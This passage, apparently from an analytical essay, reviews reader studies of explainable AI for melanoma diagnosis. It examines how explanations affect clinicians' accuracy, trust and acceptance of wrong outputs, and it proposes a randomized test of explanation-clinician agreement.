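The features selected by a clinician and those selected by the system had an average Dice coefficient of 0.27. This overlap is low, although Chanda and colleagues call it strong alignment. Clinicians agreed with each other only about as much as they agreed with the system (0.28).

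| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Same diagnosis as the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Same diagnosis when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average trust | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Average confidence in own diagnosis | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |

The system's diagnosis clearly improved balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles. The explanation added only 0.9 percentage points (p = 0.34). Trust, confidence and overall acceptance all rose significantly.

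Average trust and confidence ratings rose by only about 3.5%, less than the reported increases of 17.5% and 12.3%. The reported figures are apparently averages of the percentage change in each rating, a method that exaggerates increases. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the mean rating has not changed.

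Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trusted the system more when its features matched their own. Among cases in which the clinician and the system reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between feature overlap and trust was 0.087 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15). As a check, they repeated the calculation with trust ratings from before the clinicians saw any explanations, and found no significant correlation (−0.05). The link may be real, but overlap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more, with trust averaging 7.6 when the clinician agreed with the system and 4.8 when they disagreed.

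For a choice between two diagnoses, the effect of explanations on accuracy depends on which outputs clinicians accept more often. If *p* is the model's accuracy, then

change in accuracy = *p* × (change in acceptance of correct outputs) − (1 − *p*) × (change in acceptance of wrong outputs)

Suppose the system was right for 81% of the images in the reader study, the same as its balanced accuracy on the test set. The table then implies that acceptance of its correct diagnoses rose by about 1.8 points and acceptance of its wrong ones by 4.9. The net gain in accuracy is 0.81 × 1.8 − 0.19 × 4.9 = 0.5 points. If the same changes occurred at a hospital where the system was right for only 60% of patients, accuracy would fall by 0.9 points.

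The rise in acceptance of wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the study does not rule out a considerable increase.

A later study of a similar system did find an improvement in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% when they saw only the system's diagnosis to 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

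Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight moles, so one more correct answer raises balanced accuracy by 6.25 points, and the average gain was less than half a correct answer. The dermatologists also saw the explanations on their second reading of the same images, so some of the gain may come simply from looking again. No group saw the diagnosis without an explanation twice for comparison. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first reading may have influenced the second, but cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they see.

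They suggest several reasons why this study found a significant improvement when the earlier one did not. The new system was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and the dermatologists did not also have to rate their trust and confidence. Any of these could matter more than how closely the explanations matched the dermatologists' own reasoning, which this study did not test.

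### How a plausible explanation can mislead

A heatmap shows where a model found evidence but not what the evidence was, so clinicians have to supply the reason. In the 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, the dermatologist will assume that the model used that feature. The model may instead have used a ruler or a pen mark in the same area. If the diagnosis is wrong, the dermatologist seems to have a second reason to believe it.

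How far this misleads a clinician depends on how often they expect wrong outputs to have plausible explanations. Imagine a model that is right for 80% of patients, with plausible explanations for 75% of its correct outputs and 65% of its wrong ones. After seeing a plausible explanation, a clinician should put the chance that the output is right at

0.80 × 0.75 / (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.65) = 82%

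A clinician who believes that only 20% of wrong outputs have plausible explanations would be 94% confident that the output is correct. The explanation would have raised their confidence by 14 points, when it should have raised it by 2.

Clinicians may also check an output less closely when it matches their own view. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists' eyes stopped on an average of 16.7 points when they agreed with the explained diagnosis and 22.7 when they disagreed. The difference was similar without explanations, so the shared diagnosis seems to matter here too. If a dermatologist and the system make the same mistake, checking less closely makes the dermatologist less likely to find it.

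Explanations may be particularly risky for less experienced clinicians. In the 2024 study, participants who rarely used dermoscopy (examining skin with a magnifying device) were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, but their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations. The eye-tracking study found no relation between experience and the benefit from explanations, but it measured experience differently, in years.

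Explanations may also fail to protect clinicians from a bad model. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses worse, and showing explanations did not offset the harm.

None of these studies shows whether closer agreement between explanations and clinicians improves or worsens decisions. The melanoma studies compared having an explanation with having none. A direct test would show clinicians the same output and randomly assign them either an explanation close to what other clinicians had marked or one further from it. Both explanations should pass a faithfulness test, so that the comparison does not depend on misleading clinicians about the model.

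Such a test would need many wrong outputs, because a useful explanation should raise acceptance of correct outputs without raising acceptance of wrong ones. It would also need many clinicians. The 2024 study had 116 participants, and its interval for the change in acceptance of wrong diagnoses was 12 points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many participants.
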